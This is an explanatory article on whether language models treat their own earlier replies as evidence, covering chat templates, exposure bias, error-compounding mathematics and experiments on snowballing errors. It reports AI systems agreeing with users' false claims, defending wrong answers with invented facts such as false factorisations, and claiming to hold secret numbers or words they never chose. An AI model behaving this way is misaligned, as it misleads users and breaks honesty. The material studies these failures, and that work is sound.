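# Do language models treat their own earlier agreement as evidence? Self-conditioning and compounding sycophancy in long conversations

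## How a chatbot rereads its own answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, plus software that presents the predictions as one side of a conversation. Before each new reply, the model receives the whole conversation as input, including its own earlier replies. The effect of a model's earlier outputs on its later ones is called self-conditioning. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users more than the evidence warrants, which researchers call sycophancy. If a model wrongly agrees with a user early on, that agreement is part of the input for every later reply, and the model might keep agreeing partly for that reason. It is an open question whether self-conditioning makes sycophancy compound over a long conversation.

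### One token at a time

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, P(next token | all tokens so far). The software samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this procedure in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook.

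One example starts with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next and "the" a probability of 0.33. After the software draws "all" and appends it, the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. The model now conditions on "all" in the same way as on the five words it was given, even though "all" was only the most likely of several candidates.

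Self-conditioning in the widest sense is not a defect, since sentences would be incoherent without it. But it can also turn one unlucky token into a fluent wrong answer. In another example from the textbook, the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model probably produces "Charles", which makes "Darwin" the most likely next token. If it had produced "Alfred" instead, the most likely continuation might well have been "Russel Wallace". There is also reason to suspect that models handle their own mistakes badly, because in training they mostly learn to continue text that people wrote, while in use they continue text they wrote themselves. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

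### From tokens to a conversation

A chat is still one sequence of tokens to the model, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models. The software keeps a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for standing instructions that usually come first and that the user does not see. A template joins the messages into a single string, with special tokens to show where each message begins and whose it is. At the end, the template adds a marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there. If the developer leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

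Only a label in front of a passage marks it as the assistant's, because the model has no separate channel for its own speech. These labels affect the model's behaviour, and Hugging Face warns that a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. We can't tell from the format whether a model also gives a statement more credit because it sits under the assistant label.

Each reply starts from this string alone. Talking to a model does not change its weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI tells developers that every request is independent and stateless, and that they can continue a conversation by sending the earlier messages along with the new one. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, divides each turn into an input phase, which contains all the previous history plus the current user message, and an output phase, whose text becomes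 part of the next turn's input. Some newer interfaces store the history on the company's servers so that developers need not resend it, but the model still receives the earlier messages as input, and OpenAI bills for all of their tokens.

The "assistant" messages in a request therefore need not come from the model. OpenAI illustrates this with a knock-knock joke that the developer supplies as alternating user and assistant messages. Researchers write or alter the assistant's earlier turns, a set-up known as an injected history, and observe what the model does next.

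### What drops out between turns

Many current systems are thinking models: they write out reasoning before they answer, usually out of the user's sight. What happens to that reasoning afterwards depends on the model. According to OpenAI, its models from before GPT-5.6 do not, by default, receive the reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models do. Anthropic's *Thinking* gives a similar split. Claude Opus models from 4.5 onward, Sonnet models from 4.6 onward and the newest models in the other Claude lines keep the reasoning from all previous turns; older ones keep it only for the turn in progress. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, practice is also shifting. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, lists preserved reasoning as an option for Qwen 3.6 and as the default for Qwen 3.8 27B. For most of the period in which people have studied chatbots, then, the hidden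 reasoning vanished after each reply, and only recently has that stopped being the normal case. (These are the defaults for developers. Consumer apps may differ, and the companies do not always document what the apps do.)

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, examined what besides the text of the conversation could carry over from one turn to the next. The weights are the same for every user and do not change during use. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for the tokens already processed, but these results are a deterministic function of the tokens and the weights, so they hold no information that the tokens lack. Long-term memory features mostly save facts about the user. If a model "decides" something without writing it down, the decision does not carry over to the next turn.

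They also asked ChatGPT's voice mode to pick a secret five-digit number and score guesses at it. In all five games the assistant claimed to have chosen a number but gave scores that contradicted one another, with the first contradiction appearing between the fourth and seventh turns. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a user asking GPT-5.1 to host a game of Hangman. The model wrote that it was thinking of a secret word, then replied, when the user pressed it, that no word existed. A model's description of its own workings is usually weak evidence, but here it matches how the model is built.

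Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake, although its hidden reasoning noted that the claim seemed wrong but the point was minor. If the system discards that reasoning, only the agreement remains in the transcript on the next turn, where a polite concession looks the same as a carefully checked confirmation. If the system keeps the reasoning, the doubt could be useful later, but a bad argument for agreeing could also persist and do harm.

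On OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onward, editing an earlier message makes the system drop the reasoning that came after it. On Anthropic's newest models, the same edit can make the request fail unless the experimenter leaves out the old reasoning. An injected history on these models will therefore often lack reasoning that a natural conversation would have included, so results from one may not transfer perfectly to the other.

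### A worked example

A user says that an investment that loses 10% and then gains 10% breaks even, and the assistant agrees. Both are wrong, because the gain applies to a smaller sum than the loss did. The loss takes $100,000 down to $90,000, and a 10% gain on $90,000 brings it back only to $99,000. Each cycle multiplies the money by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. Some turns later, the user asks what $100,000 becomes after six cycles. The right answer is 0.99⁶ × $100,000, or about $94,148, but a reply that builds on the earlier agreement gives $100,000.

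Whether the assistant's first reply is sycophantic depends on what it would have said otherwise. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a simpler rule, under which a reply is sycophantic if it matches a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. That rule would also count the mistakes of a model that cannot subtract. Here, an *agreement error* is therefore a reply that endorses a user's false claim which the model would reject if asked about it neutrally. In the investment case, one can test for this by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, for the net effect of a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain. If it answers "a 1% loss", its earlier agreement was an agreement error.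 If it answers "none", it had the mathematics wrong regardless of the user's opinion.

*Sycophancy* is a broader term for agreeing with or deferring to a user more than the evidence warrants. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that it need not involve a factual error and can be implicit, as when a model proceeds as though the user's premise were true. On that view, the $100,000 reply could be sycophantic even if the assistant had never commented on the premise before.

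A model can change its answer without being sycophantic. A *warranted update* is a change that the user's information or argument justifies. Shapira and colleagues add that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right, since good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true.

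A change of answer is, on its own, weak evidence of sycophancy. Suppose the assistant correctly says that the investment loses 1% per cycle and then, after the user's next message, says that it breaks even. If the user merely insisted, the change is an agreement error. If the user explained that the "10% gain" means 10% of the original stake, so that the investment loses $10,000 and then gains $10,000, the new answer is correct and the change is warranted. If the user quoted a normally reliable source that happened to be mistaken, some movement towards the source might be reasonable even though the result is false. The model might also have given a different answer on a second attempt without any pressure, because sampling is random.

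A count of switched answers does not distinguish between these. *BASIL* (2025), a proposal for measuring sycophancy, argues that in much of the earlier research, the prompt meant to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence. Checking accuracy helps only in part, because it requires a known right answer and cannot separate a reasonable mistake from a sycophantic one. A better design compares matched prompts. Shapira and colleagues gave models each question in two versions, one neutral and one with a claim endorsing a wrong answer. To measure deference to false claims, they kept only the questions that the model got right in the neutral version when it always chose its most probable token, which removes sampling randomness from that baseline.

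Whether a model keeps or changes its answer doesn't by itself show how sycophantic it is. In a broader comparison, where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. Some of Opus's apparent independence therefore seems to be a general reluctance to change its answer.

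### Three claims to test separately

Return to the question about six cycles. If the assistant answers $100,000, it is tempting to blame the earlier agreement, but the transcript contains two statements of the same mistake. The user made the claim and the assistant endorsed it. The model may be following the user's premise and paying no attention to its own reply, in which case deleting the endorsement would change nothing. The hypothesis that early agreement feeds on itself bundles together three claims:

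1. A model's earlier outputs change its later ones.
2. They do so partly because the transcript marks them as the model's own.
3. As a result, early agreement with a user makes later agreement more likely.

A model's earlier outputs must have some effect on its later ones, given how generation works. Tests are needed to show whether they have an effect where they should not, and how large it is. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) give a clear example from a real conversation in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data in two dimensions, and three turns later asked to use t-SNE, a rival method, instead. When the earlier reply was in its input, the model copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. The model wrote correct code when that reply was removed. The equivalent test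 for the investment example is to ask the six-cycle question with the assistant's endorsement left in, taken out, or replaced by a correction, while the user's messages stay the same.

A different comparison tests whether ownership matters. It keeps the sentence "yes, that breaks even" but attributes it to the assistant in one version and to the user or a third party in another. If the effect is the same, the model is responding to the content, and the assistant label makes no difference. This is plausible, since Shapira and colleagues found that models follow false claims from many sources besides the user. If the effect is larger under the assistant label, the model shows something like choice-supportive bias, which is extra confidence in an answer because it appears as one's own earlier choice.

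It may be reasonable for a model to give its past answers some weight. When the reasoning behind an answer is gone, the answer may be the only remaining sign that someone worked the problem out. In an agreement error, however, the assistant agreed without working the problem out, so its "yes" adds no information about investments to what the user had already asserted. A model that treats that "yes" as confirmation counts the same unsupported opinion twice.

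Showing that agreement reinforces itself is harder still. The experimenter has to set the first reply, hold the user's later messages fixed, and see whether agreement rises. A correlation between early and late agreement is not enough, because some models are agreeable and some users persistent throughout a conversation. What the model later agrees with also matters. Answering $100,000 to the six-cycle question carries one mistake forward. It would be a much stronger result if the model also accepted the user's next false claim, about taxes or the weather, because that would mean the first agreement had made it more compliant in general.

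Some of the three claims could be true without the others. For example, early agreement might reinforce itself through its content alone, with the assistant label having no effect. Relabelling the old reply would then not help, but deleting or correcting it still could.

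## How errors accumulate when a model continues its own text

Researchers worried about models building on their own mistakes well before chatbots existed. In 2015, most neural language models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, and people used them for tasks such as captioning images and translating sentences. The standard training method, teacher forcing, has the network predict each word of a human-written text from the correct words before it. Even if the network predicts a wrong word, it makes its next prediction from the correct one. When the network generates new text after training, it has to continue from its own earlier words, including any wrong ones.

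Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that early mistakes could grow quickly, because a mistake may put the network in a situation that did not occur in training. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch between training and generation "exposure bias". For example, if a network trained on captions like "a dog catches a red frisbee" writes "a dog catches a dog" instead, few captions in its training data show how to continue.

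Teacher forcing creates a mismatch between training and generation. The claim that this mismatch makes errors accumulate needs separate evidence, and researchers have disagreed about how much they do.

### Why total error can grow with the square of the length

The main theoretical result comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, tested their methods on a kart-racing video game that illustrates the difficulty. A good driver rarely goes near the edge of the track, so the recordings contain little about how to get back from there. A learner that copies the driver almost perfectly will still eventually drift to the edge, where it has few examples to copy.

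Suppose that a run lasts T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert gets into, the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε (epsilon) per step. Ross and Bagnell showed that the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². Informally, the argument goes like this:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert, so the chance that it leaves the expert's path at any given step is at most ε.
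2. After that, we know nothing about how it behaves. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, and there are at most T of those.
3. Each of the T steps therefore adds at most ε × T to the expected cost, which makes εT² in total.

If mistakes had no after-effects, the total would be only εT. (Counting the remaining steps exactly gives about half of εT², but that still grows with the square of the length.)

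This is a worst case, though some tasks do show quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. One process that fits this formula is a sequence of two symbols that should strictly alternate. After one slip, the model keeps alternating, but every symbol is wrong until a second slip restores the correct order. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if each slip affected only its own symbol.

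Mistakes do so much damage in the alternating sequence because their effect never wears off by itself. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss grows only linearly, to at most uεT, under two conditions. The learner's error rate must be ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and an expert who took over after a mistake must lose no more than a fixed amount u because of it. DAgger, their training method, works towards the first condition by having the expert label situations that the learner has reached. Text often satisfies the second, at least in principle, since a writer can put "sorry, that was wrong" at almost any point and carry on, though a language model may not do so.

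### Independent errors and LeCun's argument

A simpler and better-known calculation leaves feedback out altogether. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of getting through t steps is then pᵗ. With p = 0.99, it is 37% after 100 steps. To find the length H at which the chance of success has fallen to s, we solve pᴴ = s, which gives

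H = ln(s)/ln(p).

For a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), the horizon is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) is optimistic about this relationship, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can complete, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew the opposite conclusion. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that autoregressive language models, which generate one token after another from their own output, "are doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He thought only a major redesign could fix this. He was still arguing this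 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

In an interview from the same month as the Harvard talk, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption." Fridman asked whether the truth might exert a "gravitational pull" on answers, since it is presumably well represented in the training data. LeCun said no, arguing that developers can fine-tune a model to handle perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the remaining prompts are too many and too varied for training to cover.

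Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra and lists its assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired. The conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 1% per step but, once wrong, gets back on track with probability 10% per step. In the long run it is on track 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10) = 91% of the time, but the chance that it has *never* gone wrong falls to about 0.004% after 1,000 steps. Which number matters depends on the task. One false line invalidates a proof, unless something like an automatic proof checker catches it in time, but a conversation in which the assistant errs and then corrects itself may turn out fine.

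Models sometimes correct themselves. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a web forum post, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer. The probability of error then rises and falls, whereas under (1 − e)ⁿ it can only rise. A defender of LeCun's argument conceded this for factual errors but thought a deeper problem remained, because a model's text drifts steadily away from the human text it learned from. The defender gave the example of a chess commentary in which ChatGPT writes that a queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model continues as though the queen were gone, and its later moves make less and less sense. When the defender tried again with GPT-4, it played legal moves for much longer than GPT-3.5 had, but it eventually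 lost track of the board too.

LeCun's argument has turned out to be a poor forecast. Sinha and colleagues gave models long lists of numbers to look up and add, and in 2025 GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 such steps in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. If the model never corrected a mistake, that would require an accuracy of 99.99% per step. An exponential decline is harmless if e is small enough, and the mathematics sets no lower limit on how small developers can make it.

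The formula also shows how errors accumulate without any self-conditioning. Twenty replies will contain more mistakes than five even if a fresh copy of the model writes each one with no knowledge of the others. A long conversation with many agreement errors is therefore not evidence that the early ones caused the later ones. That would require showing that p itself falls after a mistake, as Sinha and colleagues found in a range of models that answer without reasoning first. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also drops the assumption of independence, and derives the loss of reliability over a long output from the correlations between its tokens.

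### How much does exposure bias matter?

If exposure bias did serious harm, a model should write better when it continues human text than when it continues its own. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training a model on Wikipedia articles and having it continue four kinds of passages: real article text, the model's own text, real text with its words shuffled, and random words. There was no noticeable difference between the continuations of real text and those of the model's own text. Even after shuffled words, the model soon returned to fairly good prose, which the paper calls self-recovery.

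Automatic quality scores for the model's continuations were at most about 1% better after real text than after the model's own, and the gap did not widen as the preceding passages grew from 20 to 60 words. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the continuations 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's. The raters did find the continuations about 3% less consistent with the preceding passage when the model had written it, but this gap didn't grow with length either. Replacing 30% of the words in a real passage with random ones lowered an automatic score by around 10%, so a bad enough context does reduce quality, but the model's own text was apparently not bad enough to have much effect.

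He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are only proxies, and they are rather poor ones for agreement errors, because a false statement in good English can score well on all of them. The consistency rating may even be higher for the behaviour we are worried about, because after "so the investment breaks even", a paragraph that builds on the mistake fits the context at least as well as one that corrects it.

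This is easier to see in translation, because the output can be compared with a source text. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on other material, including software manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. On medical texts, 1–2% of the translations were hallucinations, meaning fluent English unrelated to the German. On the unfamiliar material, 33–35% were. One model translated a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning found on medicine packaging.

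Wang and Sennrich then continued the training with a method that scores whole translations sampled from the model, and so avoids exposure bias. The hallucination rate on the unfamiliar material fell to 26–29%, while quality on medical texts barely changed. Exposure bias therefore caused some of the hallucinations, but most remained.

To see how the mistakes persisted, they also compared the probabilities that the original model gave to the correct translation of each unfamiliar sentence and to a random, unrelated English sentence. The correct translation was clearly more likely only for the first few words. After that, once the model was partway through the unrelated sentence, it rated the continuation about as likely as that of the correct translation. Its predictions depended too much on the words it was given as its own earlier output and too little on the German. A chatbot that relied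 on its earlier "yes, that breaks even" more than on the arithmetic in front of it would be making a similar mistake, although these were small models trained on narrow data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, returned to open-ended text and tested the imitation-learning bound directly. They had a small version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a total of 512 tokens, and used a second copy, further trained on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for the expert. Accumulated error grew faster than length, at a rate they describe as near-quadratic. How much faster depended on how the software picked each token. Always taking the most probable token gave 61% more error than the minimum the model would have made without accumulation, and beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence overall, gave 70% more.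 Ordinary random sampling gave 39% more, and sampling with extra randomness gave 25% more. Always taking the most probable token also sent the model into loops. One continuation about the American Civil War consisted of a single repeated sentence about a broken blockade.

Those percentages are large enough to matter but far below the worst case. A total 70% above the minimum is 1.7 times εT, whereas εT² would be hundreds of times εT at this length. The growth had the shape the theory allows, and it fits reasonably well with the results of He and colleagues, who mostly used ordinary random sampling and judged short continuations by their general quality. Together, the three studies suggest that a model can continue its own text without much trouble when the material is familiar and the sampling is somewhat random, but does worse when the material is unfamiliar or it always picks the most likely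 token.

All of these were small models that had mostly learned from human text. Companies now also train chatbots with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for text that it writes itself. (Ranzato and colleagues proposed this as a cure for exposure bias in 2015.) The mismatch is therefore probably smaller today. But an agreement error may not depend on the mismatch, because people often endorse a false claim and then stand by it, and human text includes such conversations. A model that imitated people perfectly would have no exposure bias, since its text would be indistinguishable from theirs, but it might still follow one mistaken agreement with another because a person would.

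### A simple model of feedback between turns

The following model, which is simple enough to solve by hand, illustrates how this kind of feedback could affect a whole conversation, whatever its cause. The numbers are made up, not fitted to data.

Each of the assistant's replies is either an error or not. The chance that the next reply is an error is

a + b × (the share of earlier replies that were errors),

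with a = 0.05 and b = 0.6. After a clean record the chance is 5%, and after a record of nothing but errors it is 65%. The difference between those two figures is b, the strength of the feedback. The first reply has no record behind it, so its chance of being an error is just a.

In the long run, the share of errors settles at the value x that satisfies x = a + bx, which is a/(1 − b) = 0.05/0.4 = 12.5%. Without feedback the share would be 5%, so feedback multiplies the errors by two and a half.

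The early part of the conversation is more interesting. Let m be the expected share of errors after n replies. The expected number of errors is then nm, and the next reply adds a + bm to it, so the new share is

(nm + a + bm)/(n + 1).

If we subtract the long-run share of 12.5% from both the old share and the new one, a little algebra shows that each reply multiplies the remaining gap by (n + b)/(n + 1). From the first reply to the twentieth, the gap shrinks by a factor of

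(1.6/2) × (2.6/3) × (3.6/4) × … × (19.6/20) ≈ 0.336.

If the first reply was wrong, the share of errors starts at 100%, 87.5 points above the long-run share of 12.5%. After 20 replies the gap shrinks to 0.336 × 87.5 ≈ 29.4 points, so the expected share is about 42%. If the first reply was right, the share starts at 0%, 12.5 points below the long-run share. After 20 replies that gap shrinks to 4.2 points, so the expected share is about 8%.

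| Replies so far | Expected share of errors if the first reply was wrong | Expected share of errors if the first reply was right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 63% | 5% |
| 10 | 51% | 7% |
| 20 | 42% | 8% |
| 100 | 28% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 12% |

These shares include the first reply, but that accounts for little of the difference. With no feedback, the figures after 20 replies would be 9.75% and 4.75%, a difference of 5 points instead of 34. The 34-point difference also fades slowly, halving only when the conversation gets between five and six times longer. Two users asking the same model the same questions could therefore have quite different experiences for as long as they are likely to keep talking, only because one got an unlucky first reply.

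The long memory comes from assuming that every earlier reply counts equally. If only the latest reply matters, so that the chance of an error is 65% after an error and 5% otherwise, the long-run share of errors is still 12.5%. But the effect of the first reply is multiplied by 0.6 with each further reply, and by the tenth reply the chance of an error is about 13% if the first was wrong and 12% if it was right. Two models could therefore have the same average error rate over long conversations even though an early mistake affects one far longer than the other.

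Neither version makes the conversation stay in error permanently. In the original model, that would require b = 1, which makes the factor (n + b)/(n + 1) equal to 1, so the gap never closes. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the value of a would then have to be zero after the first reply, and every reply in a conversation that began with an error would also be an error. This assumption is extreme because it rules out even an occasional recovery.

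Lock-in can occur under milder conditions if the error rate responds nonlinearly to the share of earlier replies that were errors. Suppose the chance of an error is 5% when that share is below half and 90% otherwise. In about 99% of conversations that begin with an error, the share then never falls below half, even though the model still gets 10% of its replies right. In about 95% of conversations that begin with a correct reply, the share never reaches half, so the error rate stays at 5%.

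To tell gradual feedback from a threshold like this, an experimenter would have to vary the share of wrong replies in the history and measure the error rate at each level. Comparing an all-correct history with an all-wrong one would give only the two ends of the curve.

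## What happens when a model sees its own mistakes

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a wrong answer leads a model to make further false claims. This was easy to see in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which at the time usually gave an answer first and explained it afterwards. The test used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one particular city to another, which was never possible. To defend a wrong answer, a model has to state something specific and false, such as an incorrect factorisation or a flight that does not exist.

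A language model does a limited amount of computation before each token. Unless some standard conjectures in complexity theory are false, that is too little to test a large number for primality or to trace routes through a large network. The first token was nevertheless "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT was right 39.87% of the time and GPT-4 only 16.6%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime, for instance, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is really 9,685.)

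Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its own false claims in a new conversation, without the explanations they came from. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, including the claim that 13 divides 9,677. So ignorance does not explain most of these errors. The models apparently made them because the claims fitted the answer already in the text, which Zhang and colleagues called snowballing.

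The comparison covers only false claims, so the right reply to nearly every checking question was "no", and a model merely inclined to say no would have done well. That inclination can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4 wrongly said yes to more than half of the original questions about senators and flights. Still, a more direct test would have forced the model to begin with the opposite answer and compared the explanations.

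Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors, leaving none on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. But about 95% of the answers that GPT-4 still got wrong contained a snowballed claim, this time following from a mistake earlier in the reasoning.

Models newer than those of 2023 also commit to answers early. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from models trained to follow instructions, the correct answer still had appreciable probability when the model settled on another one. This share rose with model size. A measure of how strongly these models concentrate on a single first token also rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57, but it stayed near 0.30 in models without that training.

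*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing in long factual answers from open-weight models. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but each one was a stronger sign that another would follow. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Part of this difference arises because the smallest model made an unsupported claim 74% of the time even after a supported one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The larger model did so only 29% of the time, which left more room for an increase. But the increase was also larger in percentage points, at about 21 compared with about 6.

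False claims might also cluster because some parts of an answer concern more obscure facts than others. Chakrabarti therefore used a stronger model to score the candidate tokens and steered the weaker model away from those that showed unusual disagreement between the two. Steering only between one false claim and the next prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. The first claim was still in the text, so it had not made the second inevitable. However, the stronger model's scores carry some of its knowledge, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier mistake.

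### The running-sum experiment

To isolate that effect, Sinha and colleagues controlled what the record contained by using a very simple task. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the basic version, the user sends one word per turn, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. The dictionary stays in the input and the user supplies the words in order, so the model needs no outside knowledge or plan.

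They scored the replies in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, given the total in the model's previous reply, even if that total was wrong. Suppose "alone" is worth 46, "doubt" −64 and "adult" 84, so the totals should be 46, −18 and 66. If the model replies 46, −8 and 76, the second turn is wrong but the third is right, because −8 + 84 = 76. Turn accuracy is therefore lowered only by new errors, not by those carried forward.

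Oddly, this means a model that corrected itself and replied 66 on the third turn would be marked wrong. This probably made little difference for models that answer without reasoning, because by turn 100 they would have had to add up the whole list again without writing anything down. Sinha and colleagues found that even very large models could not reliably handle two words in one reply under those conditions.

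All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on, whereas the formula pᵗ assumes it stays constant.

One possible reason is length, since models often become less accurate on long inputs, whatever they contain. To separate this from the effect of mistakes, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When the invented history was entirely correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, and length is the natural explanation. When they kept the length fixed and raised the share of wrong replies, accuracy fell further with each increase. This is good evidence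 for self-conditioning in the narrow sense, where past errors make new errors more likely. The steady decline also looks more like gradual feedback than a threshold.

Larger models mostly overcame the problem with length, but they were still affected by seeing their own mistakes. If anything, this effect grew with size, and it also appeared in the largest models that answer without thinking.

Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it received only the most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. Removing older turns works in this task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. In most conversations, later turns depend on information in earlier ones, so deleting the history would remove necessary information.

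The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They read other researchers' published annotations of failed runs on three benchmarks, looking for signs that an agent had kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment. They depend on judgement, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it still can't find a better action.

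Records of ordinary conversations have a similar problem, because some conversations contain harder questions than others. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested chatbots on series of questions from real patients, and GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong reply but only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 40.9% and 22.0%. If one patient has a rare condition and another has a cold, the first patient's questions will all be harder, so wrong replies will cluster even if the model's earlier answers have no effect on its later ones.

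Swapping the earlier replies avoids this. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that handle video and sound, replaced all of a model's earlier replies with correct ones and compared the scores on the current question. The scores sometimes improved, but the gain was not always clear. The tasks and models differ too much to compare this result directly with the medical figures, but it is a reason not to treat a sixfold difference like GPT-5's as the size of the effect.

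### Does thinking remove the effect?

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models did about equally well at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues conclude that thinking fixes self-conditioning, and they suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right rather than to produce the most likely text. The software also drops the reasoning from earlier turns, which may reduce their influence and let the model work on each new turn independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier turns.

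Reinforcement learning alone can't be enough to protect a model from the effect of its own mistakes, because the same Qwen3 models were vulnerable when thinking was switched off.

Writing out reasoning is not always enough either. The Gemma 3 models are not thinking models, but they can be prompted to think step by step. When the history showed only their final answers, they soon ignored this instruction and gave only an answer. This is also self-conditioning, but on the format of the earlier replies rather than their errors. The experimenters therefore had to keep the earlier reasoning in the history, and used a program to insert mistakes into it. The models again did worse when the history contained more mistakes.

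| Set-up | Reasons before answering | Earlier reasoning in the history | Wrong history lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off | No | None | Yes |
| Qwen3, thinking on | Yes | Removed | No |
| Gemma 3, told to think step by step | Yes | Kept, with mistakes written in | Yes |

The table doesn't include a thinking model whose earlier reasoning stays in the history, which is the default for many of the newest models. If Qwen3 did well mainly because its old reasoning was gone, those models may be more affected by their past mistakes than the result suggests, but if fresh reasoning was what helped, they should be fine. This is hard to test because changing only the old answers leaves reasoning that contradicts them, and the model may then respond to the contradiction. Qwen3's immunity on sums also may not extend to other material, where some thinking models do follow wrong histories.

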